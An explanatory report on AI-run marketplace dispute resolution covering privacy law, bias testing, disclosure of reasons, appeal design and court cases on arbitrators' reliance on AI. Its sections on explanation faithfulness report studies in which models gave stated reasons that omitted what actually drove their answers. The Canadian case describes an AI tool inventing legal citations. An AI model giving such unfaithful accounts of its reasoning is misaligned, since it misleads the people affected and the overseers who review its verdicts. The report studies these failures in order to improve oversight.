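In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The EU has not adopted this change, which has lost support. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed in the Council to keep the present definition and add standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The new wording would also clarify when someone counts as identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

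Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position. Rudl expects this to happen in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org. In mid-November the site's topic page, *Digitaler Omnibus*, still described the GDPR changes as planned. For now, operators have to use the present definition and the 2025 judgment to determine whether their coded case files are personal data.

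### A live system must know whom to pay

Researchers who study past disputes don't need to know who the buyer was. They can delete the names, destroy any list linking codes to names, and cut every frame that shows a face. This makes the test less realistic, because the model's task is easier or harder with cropped pictures than with the originals.

A marketplace operator cannot fully anonymise an open case, because it has to send the refund to the right account, let the parties appeal and answer a seller who asks why the money has gone. Until the case is over, the realistic aim is to keep identities away from people and software that don't need them.

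The SRB's procedure is a reasonable model. The employees who checked identities and those who read the comments worked with separate data, and the codes existed so that the SRB could later prove it had considered every comment. On a marketplace, the payment system could hold the accounts and issue a random case number. The deciding system would receive the redacted file under that number and return a winner, and the payment system would then move the money. Using a new number for each case would also prevent the deciding system from building a profile of a user.

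Redaction has to come after the authenticity checks. Masking a face or an address changes the file, so a signature that proves where a photograph came from will no longer match. Many redaction tools also delete the time and device data. The operator should check the original and give the jurors only the result and the redacted copy. It should also keep the original until the appeal deadline has passed, in case the redaction covered evidence central to the dispute, such as a crack in the product.

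### Hiding identities from the model that decides

The instructions for *CyberJurors* include fields for "buyer details" and "seller details", which the model reads at the first step. Names, regions or other personal details might affect the verdict, but Sun and colleagues do not test this. The seller's country helped predict rulings in the eBay program, and a language model could pick up a similar pattern from past cases or from its general training.

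Taking out a name or region removes the most direct route to this kind of bias but leaves others, including dialect, spelling mistakes, the look of a room and the cost of delivery. An operator can measure what remains by running the same case several times with different names and regions and counting how often the winner changes. Because the model's output varies even when the case is unchanged, the operator should compare the result with repeated runs of the unaltered case. If 4% of verdicts change between identical runs and 9% change when the name is changed, the name probably affects the verdict.

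The disadvantage of removing complainants' identities is that the model cannot detect when the same person complains repeatedly. Suppose that in one month 980 honest buyers file one refund claim each and 20 fraudsters file ten each. The fraudsters are 2% of the buyers but file 200 of the 1,180 claims, or 17%. A juror who sees one file at a time has to treat each of those claims as a first complaint.

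Full account histories would fix this, but they would defeat the purpose of removing personal data, and one wrong verdict could again count against a user in the next. A better compromise is a separate fraud check that examines the accounts and sends the jurors only specific findings about the evidence. A finding such as "This photograph also appears in another claim" is relevant to the case and the buyer can answer it, whereas a label such as "High-risk customer" is vague and hard to rebut. The operator could also keep the number of earlier claims out of the first verdict and have a person review cases where the history seems important.

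This arrangement will miss fraudsters who use new photographs and a new account each time, but account histories would miss many of them too.

### How long to keep the files, and whether to train on them

Once a refund is final, the parties have little use for the dispute file, but the operator may still want it for audits, fraud detection and training. Because storage is also cheap, operators will tend to keep files unless there is a fixed date for deletion.

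Different parts of a case file need different retention periods. The operator needs the videos and chat until the last date for an appeal or a court claim. After that, it usually needs only the verdict, the version of the model and rules, and a redacted copy of the reasons. It could keep a small random sample of complete files longer for auditors, under tighter access. Digital fingerprints of photographs are useful against repeated fraud and reveal much less than the photographs, but they are still personal data if the operator links them to an account.

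Training on case files raises a different problem, because the parties submitted their evidence to settle one dispute. The least intrusive way to learn from a case is probably to keep only general rules, like the precedents in *CyberJurors*, which are written under instructions to leave out details of the individual case. A rule about undisclosed defects, for example, identifies nobody. But the collection of precedents also stores the past cases. To delete a buyer's case properly, the operator has to remove the stored record and the numerical summary used for searching, and check that the rules contain no personal data.

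Sun and colleagues also plan to fine-tune models on the jurors' reasons, which means adjusting a model's internal settings using those texts as examples. They hope this will correct the models' bias towards buyers. Fine-tuned models can reproduce parts of their training text, and deleting the source file afterwards does not remove what the model has learned from it, so any redaction has to happen before training. Jurors' reasons are shorter and less personal than the parties' evidence, but a juror can easily repeat a name or an address from the chat.

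EU lawmakers are also debating the legal basis for training AI on personal data. Under the Council's position, as Rudl describes it in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, companies could do this without pseudonymising the data if they have a "legitimate interest", and people would have a right to object. In a dispute process, that right would be of little use unless the operator explained it when collecting the evidence. A buyer waiting for a refund may also worry that objecting will harm their case. The operator could avoid this by waiting until after the verdict to ask for permission to train on the data, and by keeping the answer out of the dispute file.

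## What the parties are told about the system and its reasons

A buyer should know that software decided the case before the marketplace asks for permission to train on the case file. Sun and colleagues call for transparency, which can be divided into four disclosures that help different people at different times.

| Disclosure | Who needs it most | When | What it lets them do |
|---|---|---|---|
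| That the operator uses AI, and in what role | Both parties | Before they submit evidence | Ask for a human, where that is possible |
| The rules the software applies | Buyers and new sellers | Before the sale | Keep the right evidence, or object to a rule |
| The reasons in this case | The losing party | With the verdict | Find a mistake and decide whether to appeal |
| Error rates by type of party and dispute | Parties, auditors and consumer groups | Before the parties choose a procedure, and again with the verdict | Judge how far to trust the result |

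In some places the law gives people a right to notice and an explanation. But a seller learns very little from terms of service that state that the platform "may use AI" without explaining the AI's role.

The rules are most useful before a dispute arises. A buyer who had read the eight rules in *CyberJurors* would know that written descriptions count for more than display pictures, and could ask the seller to confirm in the chat that the vacuum cleaner charges. The prompt and the choice of model can also affect the result. In the Kleros test, ten verdicts switched from the customer to the company when a new version of the same model applied the same rules. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that if AI output supports a judicial decision, both the prompt and the choice of model must be open to challenge. The same argument applies to marketplaces, although they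 are not courts.

The right error rate to give a party depends on when they read it. Someone choosing between software and people can use the earlier estimates that *CyberJurors* wrongly rejects about 41% of buyers and 19% of sellers who have a winning case. A party who has just lost needs to know how many losing parties would have won if people had decided the case. By the same estimates, that is about 23% of losing buyers and 35% of losing sellers.

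The system is harder on buyers overall, yet human jurors would be more likely to disagree with a verdict against a seller than with one against a buyer. This is because sellers win most disputes, so any verdict for a seller is more likely to match the jury's. An operator that published only one pair of figures could make the system look biased in whichever direction it preferred.

### How the summary can differ from the votes

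The reasons in a particular case are the hardest of the four to disclose accurately. In *CyberJurors*, the vote count alone decides the winner. Sun and colleagues call the written summary that comes with each verdict an "interpretable justification", but it is produced by a separate request to the model. That request tells the model to act as an administrative secretary and report the main arguments, how heated the debate is and which side opinion favours, without asking it to explain why the winner won.

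A majority can agree on the winner without agreeing on a reason. Suppose nine jurors vote for the buyer of the vacuum cleaner, five because the buyer complained at once and four because they doubt the seller's video. The other eight all vote for the seller because used goods often have faults. The most common argument is then an argument for the losing side. An accurate summary of the arguments would puzzle both parties, but combining them into a single line of reasoning would describe a view that no juror held.

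The individual jurors' reasons have a similar weakness. The prompt for the final step puts the verdict before the reasoning. A language model writes its answer in order, and Sun and colleagues ran this one without its optional hidden reasoning, so the listed reasons can't have produced the vote. The model analysed the evidence in earlier steps, so the vote has some basis, but the list may leave out whatever decided it. This would be easy to change, since the prompt for the single models put the reasoning first.

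The paper's formulas also seem to contain a timing error, because the summary that accompanies the verdict covers the previous round's reasons. If several jurors switched sides in the last round, the parties would read the arguments from before the switch. Taken literally, the formulas would produce no summary for a case that ended after one round, as easy cases typically do. The released code may handle this differently, and an operator should check.

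Jurors also read each other's reasons, so a mistaken but well-written argument can spread. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI models that judge whether answers are correct. When a wrong answer came with a plausible explanation, the models rejected it about 13 percentage points less often. Of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when shown no explanation, they accepted more than a third once a plausible one was added, but only 10% when the added explanation offered no real support. A badly reasoned but well-written argument about the flashing light could persuade other jurors in the same way.

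### Experiments on stated reasons

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what drove the model's answer. They test this indirectly because nobody can read the cause of an answer directly from the model.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, started from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's other answers. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people or situations and asked for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease, with an explanation. They then picked a similar case that differed in at most two details. Five other models predicted the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers repeated this for 7,000 pairs of cases and measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

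gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the proportion by which explanations reduced the predictors' errors, so a rise from 70% to 80% correct would be a gain of a third. Gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the stated reasons contained information about every model tested. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This counts against using a second, more eloquent model to write the reasons for a verdict.

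But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Its explanation had not mentioned the people's sex, which changed the decision. Beyond a modest level of ability, larger models' explanations were not reliably better, so an operator can't count on an upgrade to solve the problem.

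Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, examined a reason that losing buyers often receive, that something was missing. Small open models chose among several candidates, such as films, each with a short profile, and named a fact missing from a rejected candidate's profile. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying that fact and asked again. In only one of the three designs did this change the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. About 32% of the specific complaints named a fact that was already in the profile. A buyer who loses for "not providing a video of the battery" can quickly check whether they had in fact provided one.

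None of these experiments used marketplace disputes or tested the model that *CyberJurors* runs on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that conclusions about faithfulness vary with the task, the model and the measurement method. An operator would therefore have to test the reasons on its own cases.

Supporters of automation can reply that human jurors also reconstruct their reasons. A juror who disliked the seller's tone may write only about the battery, perhaps without noticing that the tone affected the vote. A human jury's verdict is also a vote count, so jurors in the majority may likewise have different reasons. This is a fair reply to anyone who holds software to a standard that volunteer jurors do not meet.

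It doesn't make the software's reasons any more reliable, though, and 17 strangers are less likely than 17 copies of one model to all leave the same influence out of their reasons. Software also has an advantage, because an operator can rerun a case with one fact changed and the model won't remember its first vote, as a human juror would.

### Which fact would have reversed the verdict

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the facts that would have reversed the verdict. Its advantage over ordinary reasons is that anyone with access to the system can test it by rerunning the case with that change and seeing who wins.

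When a model is asked which fact would have changed its verdict, its answer is often wrong or useless. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on simple predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 given their age and education. Each model described a change that would have reversed its prediction, and the researchers then gave the changed case to the same model in a fresh session. On the income questions, 97% of the changes reversed the prediction, but many were far larger than necessary. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 described the largest house in the data in 46% of cases. In a consumer dispute, a buyer who lost a claim over a vacuum cleaner might similarly be told that they would have won if it had arrived in pieces, which wouldn't help them understand what their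 claim lacked.

When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse a prediction, the models overcorrected, and only 36% of the changes reversed the income predictions. A buyer who collected the evidence suggested by such an answer would probably lose again.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten open models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to reverse the models' own answers. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. When the researchers asked the models to identify the key reasons before editing, the edits more closely matched the passages that people considered important, but reversed the models' answers less often. An operator that chose its explanations by how sensible they looked to staff could end up with less accurate ones.

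The operator therefore has to make the changes itself. In the charging dispute, it would take the model's written record of the evidence, change one entry, and run the remaining steps in a fresh session. It would need several runs for each change, because *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run's output as definitive.

In an invented example, the software's verdict favors the seller by 14 votes to 3, although the human jury sided with the buyer. The operator runs each version of the case ten times.

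| Change to the file | Average votes for the buyer, out of 17 | What the buyer learns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | – |
| The battery reads 40% on delivery, not 2% | 2 | The reading itself hardly mattered |
| The battery still reads 2% after an hour on the charger | 12 | A longer video could reverse the verdict |
| The seller's pre-sale video is missing | 7 | Discrediting that video would not be enough |
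| The buyer complained a week later, not on delivery | 3 | The prompt complaint had no effect |

The 2% reading persuades few jurors because a working vacuum cleaner can also arrive with an empty battery. They lack proof that the battery stays empty on the charger, which the buyer can still film. The last row probably shows a mistake, because the prompt complaint won the buyer the case before the human jury. A readable summary might well mention the prompt complaint as a point in the buyer's favour, and readers would not suspect that it had made no difference to the vote.

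Because this method changes only the written record, it doesn't reveal whether the model misread the video. It may also miss facts that matter only in combination. The operator chooses which facts to change and could avoid awkward ones, such as the buyer's region, so an auditor should set part of the list. A dishonest buyer also learns from the results what to fake. At the 6 cents per run assumed earlier, the 50 runs in the example would cost about $3, which is too much to spend on every dispute over a cheap item but reasonable when a losing party asks. Rerunning only the later steps would cost less.

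### What makes a decision feel fair

Experiments have mostly measured whether people find an explanation fair, and they may not find an accurate one fair. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* reports that participants in an experiment by Chen and co-authors rated a human judge as procedurally fairer than a robot judge in three kinds of case, including a consumer retail arbitration.

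In a larger study from the same line of research, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), 7,651 participants assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Overall, the fairness gap disappeared when a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, although for some groups it only narrowed. It disappeared even when the human's scrutiny was minimal. An operator could therefore get most of the credit for human involvement by having an employee barely look at the file.

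Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, told 929 people in Germany that an AI system was allocating things such as work tasks, garden plots and kindergarten places. Each person got the result they wanted in two of the four scenarios, and getting it was the strongest predictor of how fair they found the system. The researchers also gave participants either no explanation, a short list of the factors considered, or a long technical description with a diagram of a neural network. Whether and how the system was explained had no overall effect on perceived fairness, even among people who had not got what they wanted.

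On a marketplace where sellers win 63% of disputes, sellers will probably rate any procedure as fairer than buyers do, so an operator surveying satisfaction should compare losers with losers. However, in three experiments on consumer disputes that did not involve AI, people considered courts more just than arbitration regardless of who won, according to Public Citizen's *Study reports consumers find courts fairer than arbitration*. The researchers attributed this to consumers' doubts about arbitration's legitimacy and their unfamiliarity with it, and automated verdicts are even less familiar.

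Reasons about the individual case seem to help more than general information about the system. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany official letters about refugee transfers, daycare places and university admission. Some letters came from a person and others from an automated system. Each contained no reason, a statement that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, the general criteria, or the criteria with an explanation of the individual case. That explanation was either an ordinary reason or a changed fact that would have led to a different result.

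Ordinary individual reasons raised the fairness rating of automated decisions by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, and that of human decisions by 0.8. Changed-fact explanations, which can be tested, raised ratings almost as much overall, so an operator would lose little in perceived fairness by using them instead. With either kind of individual explanation, human decisions were rated only about 0.2 points fairer than automated ones, down from about half a point or more.

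The same experiment shows why perceived fairness is a poor measure of quality. The bare statement about applicable regulations raised the rating of automated decisions by 0.3 points, even though it gave the reader no information about the case. The researchers wrote the individual explanations themselves rather than taking them from a working AI system. Participants could not tell a true explanation from an invented one, and neither can a buyer who receives a well-written summary. The decisions were also hypothetical, and someone who has just lost $60 may give lower ratings.

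### A notice that a buyer can use

A notice is better judged by what the losing party can do with it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) asks whether the person affected can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial second look, and receive an explanation and remedy that make sense. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which is about decisions by public agencies, suggests telling people what evidence an appeal would need, to help them find mistakes and focus on the points in dispute. Arnone and Giacalone (2026), in *Designing Inclusive Crypto-Asset Dispute Resolution*, would add a plain statement of the system's uncertainty and limits.

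The example below applies this advice to the invented verdict for the seller. It uses the error rate that Sun and colleagues' figures imply for a simulated vote of 14 to 3.

> We have refused your refund. Software made this decision, and no person has checked it. Its simulated jurors voted 14 to 3 for the seller. Your video shows the battery at 2% on delivery, and the seller's video shows it charging before the sale. Our rules require conclusive evidence of a serious fault. We reran the case with different facts and found that you would probably have won with a video showing the battery still at 2% after an hour on the charger. Complaining promptly made no difference. In past cases with the same vote, human jurors chose the buyer about one time in three. You can appeal to a person for free within 14 days and add new evidence. Your appeal should show that the battery does not charge.

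A buyer who reads this can film the vacuum cleaner charging for an hour. An appeal is worth making if the battery is still at 2%, but not if it has reached 30%, because the vacuum cleaner is then working.

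## Human review, appeal and liability for wrong verdicts

The buyer in the sample notice knows that software refused the refund, what evidence is missing and how to reach a person. Most people who wrongly lose have less information, and many give up long before anyone corrects the mistake.

### Why wrong verdicts go unchallenged

Some losing parties never notice that the verdict was wrong. A seller usually knows whether the vacuum cleaner charged before the sale, but a buyer who reads that faults are normal in used goods may conclude that the rules gave them no claim. Tan (2026), in *Complaints about online platforms often go nowhere*, points out that people who are wrongly told they have no case tend to give up, so the error stays hidden and the system gets no feedback. Tan is discussing chatbots that give legal advice, but a wrongly refused refund can go unnoticed for the same reason.

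Some buyers notice a wrong verdict but have little reason to appeal. If a buyer puts the chance of success at one in three, an appeal over a $30 item is worth $10 on average. Filming a vacuum cleaner on its charger for an hour and writing to the operator may be too much work for $10. A seller with many disputes can reuse the same arguments and may also have an account rating to protect, so sellers will probably appeal more often than buyers.

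Reaching a person can also be difficult. Tan cites Australian research on people who had problems with digital services. Dissatisfaction was highest over refunds that people believed they were owed (84%), followed by having no way to contact someone who could help (83%). An employee who does answer may be able to explain the rule but not reopen the case.

Outside reviewers often disagree with platforms' decisions. Appeals Centre Europe, which mainly handles users' disputes with social media platforms, overturned more than three quarters of the original decisions in 1,500 disputes, according to Tan. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal to an outside body, so the figure is a poor measure of how often platforms err overall. But it suggests that an internal complaints process can leave many bad decisions uncorrected.

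Winning an appeal does not guarantee a refund. By then the operator may have paid the other party, who may have withdrawn the money or abandoned the account. The operator could hold disputed payments until the appeal deadline, but honest sellers would wait weeks for their money. For small sums, it would be better for the operator to refund the successful appellant from its own funds and try to recover the money afterwards, because the operator chose to use the software and can spread the cost over all its users.

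Losses beyond the disputed payment are even harder to recover. A buyer may have paid for a replacement vacuum cleaner in the meantime, and a seller may have lost an account and the sales that came with it. A platform's dispute process normally decides only who gets the payment, so recovering other losses requires a separate claim, often in court.

### How many errors survive appeal

Suppose that software issues 10,000 verdicts, each with one loser, and that 27% are wrong, the rate at which *CyberJurors* disagreed with human juries. Suppose also that 5% of losers appeal, whether or not the verdict was right, and that reviewers correct 70% of the wrong verdicts they review.

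There are 2,700 wrong verdicts. Of these, 135 reach a reviewer, who corrects about 95. The other 2,605 survive, or 96.5% of all the errors:

surviving errors = 10,000 × 0.27 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.70) ≈ 2,605

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Scenario | Errors that reach a reviewer | Errors that reviewers correct | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 135 | 95 | 2,605 |
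| Reviewers correct every error they see | 135 | 135 | 2,565 |
| 10% of losers appeal | 270 | 189 | 2,511 |
| 20% of people who wrongly lost appeal | 540 | 378 | 2,322 |
| Reviewers also check 1,000 other verdicts at random | 405 | 284 | 2,416 |
| Reviewers also check 1,000 other verdicts with a close vote | 465 | 326 | 2,374 |

Perfect reviewers would correct only 40 more verdicts, because so few errors reach them. An operator that wants fewer errors should first make appeals easier and look for mistakes itself. The last row assumes that a third of the close verdicts are wrong, roughly the rate that Sun and colleagues' figures imply for a simulated vote of 14 to 3 for the seller. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, argues more generally that appointing competent reviewers is not enough, and that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach them.

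Reviewers also make new mistakes. In the starting scenario, 365 of the 500 appeals come from people who rightly lost. If reviewers wrongly reverse a tenth of those verdicts, they add about 37 errors, and the net gain from appeals falls from 95 corrected verdicts to 58.

The average also doesn't show which side benefits from appeals. For 10,000 verdicts, the earlier estimates for *CyberJurors* imply that about 1,546 buyers and 1,162 sellers would wrongly lose. If 3% of losing buyers and 10% of losing sellers appeal, there would still be only a little over 500 appeals in total. But if reviewers correct 70% of the errors in those appeals, about 81 of the sellers and 32 of the buyers would have their verdicts corrected. Appeals would therefore widen the existing gap between the number of buyers and sellers who wrongly lose.

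### How often reviewers follow a wrong recommendation

A correction rate of 70% may be optimistic. People tend to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but adds that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether the person is accountable for the result.

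Lawyers Weekly's *Cognitive surrender* (2026) summarises three experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the Wharton business school, in which 1,372 people worked through reasoning problems and could consult an AI assistant. The researchers secretly made the assistant give confident, plausible but wrong answers on half the trials. Participants followed the assistant 93% of the time when it was right and still followed it 80% of the time when it was wrong.

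If appeal reviewers behaved like this, they would correct only 27 of the 135 wrong verdicts. They would also overturn 7% of the 365 correct ones, adding about 26 errors. Paying people to review all 500 cases would therefore reduce the number of wrong verdicts by only about one. Trained reviewers with a complaint in front of them should do better than participants solving logic puzzles, but the operator has to measure how much better.

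Experience in the subject does not remove the problem. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with an inaccurate score labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the suggested score was five out of ten in both versions of the task, but the work deserved eight in one and two in the other. The researchers measured how far each expert's own mark was from the correct one.

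When the suggested score was too harsh, this remaining error was 22% larger under the AI label. When the score was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. Because experts could also correct a score partway, the result doesn't mean that they missed 22% more errors. It is still a warning for appeals, because a wrongly refused refund resembles a harsh score. In both cases, the mistake harms the person being assessed, and it stands if the reviewer does nothing. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), one of the researchers said that people tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it.

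Doctors showed a similar tendency in a July 2026 study in PLOS Digital Health. According to Digital Health Insights, a health technology site, they assessed a treatment for a fictitious disease in patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as either more or less sensitive to it. The doctors tended to trust the classification even when the treatment results contradicted it.

A model's confident tone can mislead reviewers if they treat it as evidence. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots on 60 cases in Indian contract law. High-confidence errors made up 31.7% of results for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2). Meta AI often applied rules that Parliament had since changed, while rating its own confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. Operators should therefore show reviewers a model's stated confidence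 only after checking that high scores mean fewer errors.

Some evidence supports showing reviewers the AI's prediction. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in that experiment automated the cases in which the AI was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people, who were shown the AI's prediction. That policy is meant to produce the best results across all cases. An appeal reviewer has the narrower task of finding the software's mistakes, and is more likely to miss them after reading its answer.

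### What a reviewer needs

The reviewer must be able to change the verdict and transfer the money without a manager's permission. An employee who has to justify every reversal but can confirm a verdict with one click will confirm too many. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require reviewers to give a written reason whether they agree or disagree with a verdict, and audit a sample of agreements to find reviewers who approve everything.

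The reviewer needs the original evidence as well as the software's summary and the redacted copies. The losing party should be able to add evidence and answer anything new the other side submits.

If a careful review takes 15 minutes, the 500 appeals from the example's 10,000 verdicts would take one employee 125 hours, or about three weeks. An operator can manage that much more easily than a careful review of every case. With a quota of two minutes per appeal, the reviewer might not have time to watch both videos in the vacuum cleaner dispute.

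The software's verdict is hard to hide from a reviewer who knows that the buyer has appealed, because the appeal shows that the buyer lost. To hide it, the operator could mix appeals with disputes that people decide from the start, and present them all in the same format. The reviewer would record a provisional decision with reasons, then see the software's verdict, and could still change the decision with a written explanation. This order keeps the reviewer's first view independent but still lets the reviewer use the software's findings, such as a contradiction in the chat log that the reviewer missed.

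The operator can test how well reviewers correct wrong verdicts by adding old cases with known errors to their workload. With 200 such cases, a correction rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The operator should also add cases with correct verdicts, because otherwise reviewers could score well by reversing every verdict.

### The Canadian award that cited invented cases

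A professional who signs a decision can also fail to check what the software contributed. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) as the first publicly reported case in which a court annulled an arbitral award because of AI-generated reasoning.

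The dispute was much larger than a consumer claim. Centre de Santé Osman, which provides accommodation for adults in care, claimed an estimated CAD 1,225,000 from a public health authority for a period when it had declared beds available but was not paid. Osman had 90 days under the contract to send a written notice of disagreement. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, but Osman's trade association sent the notice only in August 2024. In July 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, held a half-day hearing on whether the notice was too late. He dismissed the claim a month later.

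Osman and the association asked the court to set the award aside on two grounds. They first argued that the 90-day limit broke Quebec's rule against shortening limitation periods by contract. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument. A court cannot annul an award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong, and Quebec's Court of Appeal had already accepted that a contract may require notice of a claim within a fixed time.

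The second argument concerned the sources in the award. Jeanniot had relied on an article by a legal scholar, three court decisions and another arbitral award, none of which existed. The reference numbers of the three decisions led to unrelated cases, and a public legal publisher confirmed that the other award was fictitious. These were the only authorities cited to support the arbitrator's own reasoning, since the remaining references appeared in summaries of the parties' arguments.

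The health authority objected that nobody had produced expert evidence of AI use. Sheehan held that the ordinary civil standard applied, under which a fact need only be more likely than not, and concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to check the result. The judgment gives several reasons why this matters. The parties choose an arbitrator personally, in this case from a list of ten names, and the arbitrator must keep the deliberations secret. People also often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to write down the reasons for it.

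Under Sheehan, arbitrators may use research assistants, and reliable AI tools for similar work. A court should consider how serious the breach was, whether it undermined the procedure and how far it affected the award. Minor use of AI, or false references on a less important point, could lead to a different outcome. In this case the false references were central, so a party could reasonably believe that a proper check would have made the arbitrator reconsider.

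Mayer Brown reports that Jeanniot gave Global Arbitration Review a different account. He said he wrote the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities and did not check them. If so, the software may not have decided anything. Invented citations prove that nobody checked them, but they are weaker evidence that AI decided the outcome. The ruling is easier to defend on the narrower ground that the parties had paid for a reasoned decision and received one with no genuine legal support.

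Osman won a new arbitration but none of the CAD 1,225,000, and the parties got 60 days to choose another arbitrator. Osman may lose again, because genuine case law on contractual notice periods supports a result close to the one in the annulled award. It also had to act quickly, because Quebec allows three months to challenge an award. The two applications were filed only days before the deadline.

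Courts in other countries would apply different rules to such a case. Mayer Brown explains that a challenger in England would have to show a serious irregularity that caused substantial injustice, so the challenge could fail if the result would have been the same anyway. French law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person, and a court could annul an award that software had actually decided.

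Consent can also affect whether a challenge to an award succeeds. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls drafting an award in South Africa in 1999 as an arbitrator's assistant. The arbitrator directed the work and edited the draft. The losing company claimed that the arbitrator had delegated his decision, but the Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed to the assistant's role. Parties who opt in to the AAA's AI Arbitrator would likewise have a weak case if they complained only that AI was involved, though a complaint that the human arbitrator had signed the award without reading it would be stronger.

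Without invented citations, excessive reliance on AI is much harder to prove, a problem that a consumer in California had already run into.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

John LaPaglia bought computer games on Steam, the US company Valve's platform. In October 2023 he filed for arbitration with the AAA, alleging that Valve's anticompetitive conduct had raised the prices he paid. He estimated his loss at $3,266.72. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard his claim together with those of 22 other people and ruled for Valve on every point in January 2025.

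LaPaglia asked a federal court to annul the award. He argued that the arbitrator had combined the claims without his consent, refused to hear relevant evidence and outsourced the arbitrator's role to AI. The Steam agreement promised a neutral arbitrator and a written decision with reasons, which LaPaglia took to mean a decision by a human.

LaPaglia's evidence that the arbitrator had used AI was thin. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reproduces the main passages from both sides. LaPaglia pointed to statements in the award that had no source and that nobody had raised in the arbitration, including a claim that Roblox, a children's game platform, had succeeded with horror elements. A law clerk also asked ChatGPT about the Roblox paragraph, and the response was that its awkward, repetitive wording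 suggested AI. Globes' *Can AI "illusions" invalidate an arbitration award?* adds that the arbitrator had told the lawyers he wanted to finish before a trip to the Galapagos Islands, and that he left on the day he sent the award.

Valve replied that the only purported evidence was a chatbot's opinion on one paragraph of a 27-page award. It also noted that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyers in the arbitration for submitting AI-invented citations. The unsourced statements were a legitimate reason for suspicion, but people in a hurry also write vague and inaccurate paragraphs, and ChatGPT cannot determine who wrote the statements.

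In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation*, the US District Court for the Southern District of California never decided whether the arbitrator had used AI. Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction on 9 December 2025. The Federal Arbitration Act lets parties ask for an award to be annulled but does not by itself give federal courts jurisdiction over the request. Because LaPaglia's request raised no question of federal law, he needed a dispute worth more than $75,000 with a party from another state. The arbitrator had awarded no money, and the judge held that she could not use the value of the original claim instead. LaPaglia suggested that his lawyers' fees would exceed the threshold, but he had not shown how much they were.

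Valve had meanwhile gone to a state court in Washington, which Valve says confirmed the award in June 2025. Globes still described the California case as undecided in August 2026, eight months after the dismissal.

Because of the threshold, most consumers have to bring a challenge in a state court. But under the US Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Jules v. Andre Balazs Properties*, a federal court that had jurisdiction over a lawsuit and paused it for arbitration can later confirm or annul the award (Feliu, *Feliu Case Summaries June 2026*, 2026). LaPaglia had gone straight to arbitration, so there was no paused lawsuit to return to. Daily Jus' *AI and Exceeding Power* (2025) notes that even in the right court, US awards are rarely annulled, and that courts intervene when arbitrators stray from their assigned role, not when they do the job badly.

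The AAA's guidance now requires arbitrators to exercise independent judgement, check AI outputs against trusted sources and disclose the tools they use, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. With such disclosure, LaPaglia would not have had to guess about the Roblox paragraph.

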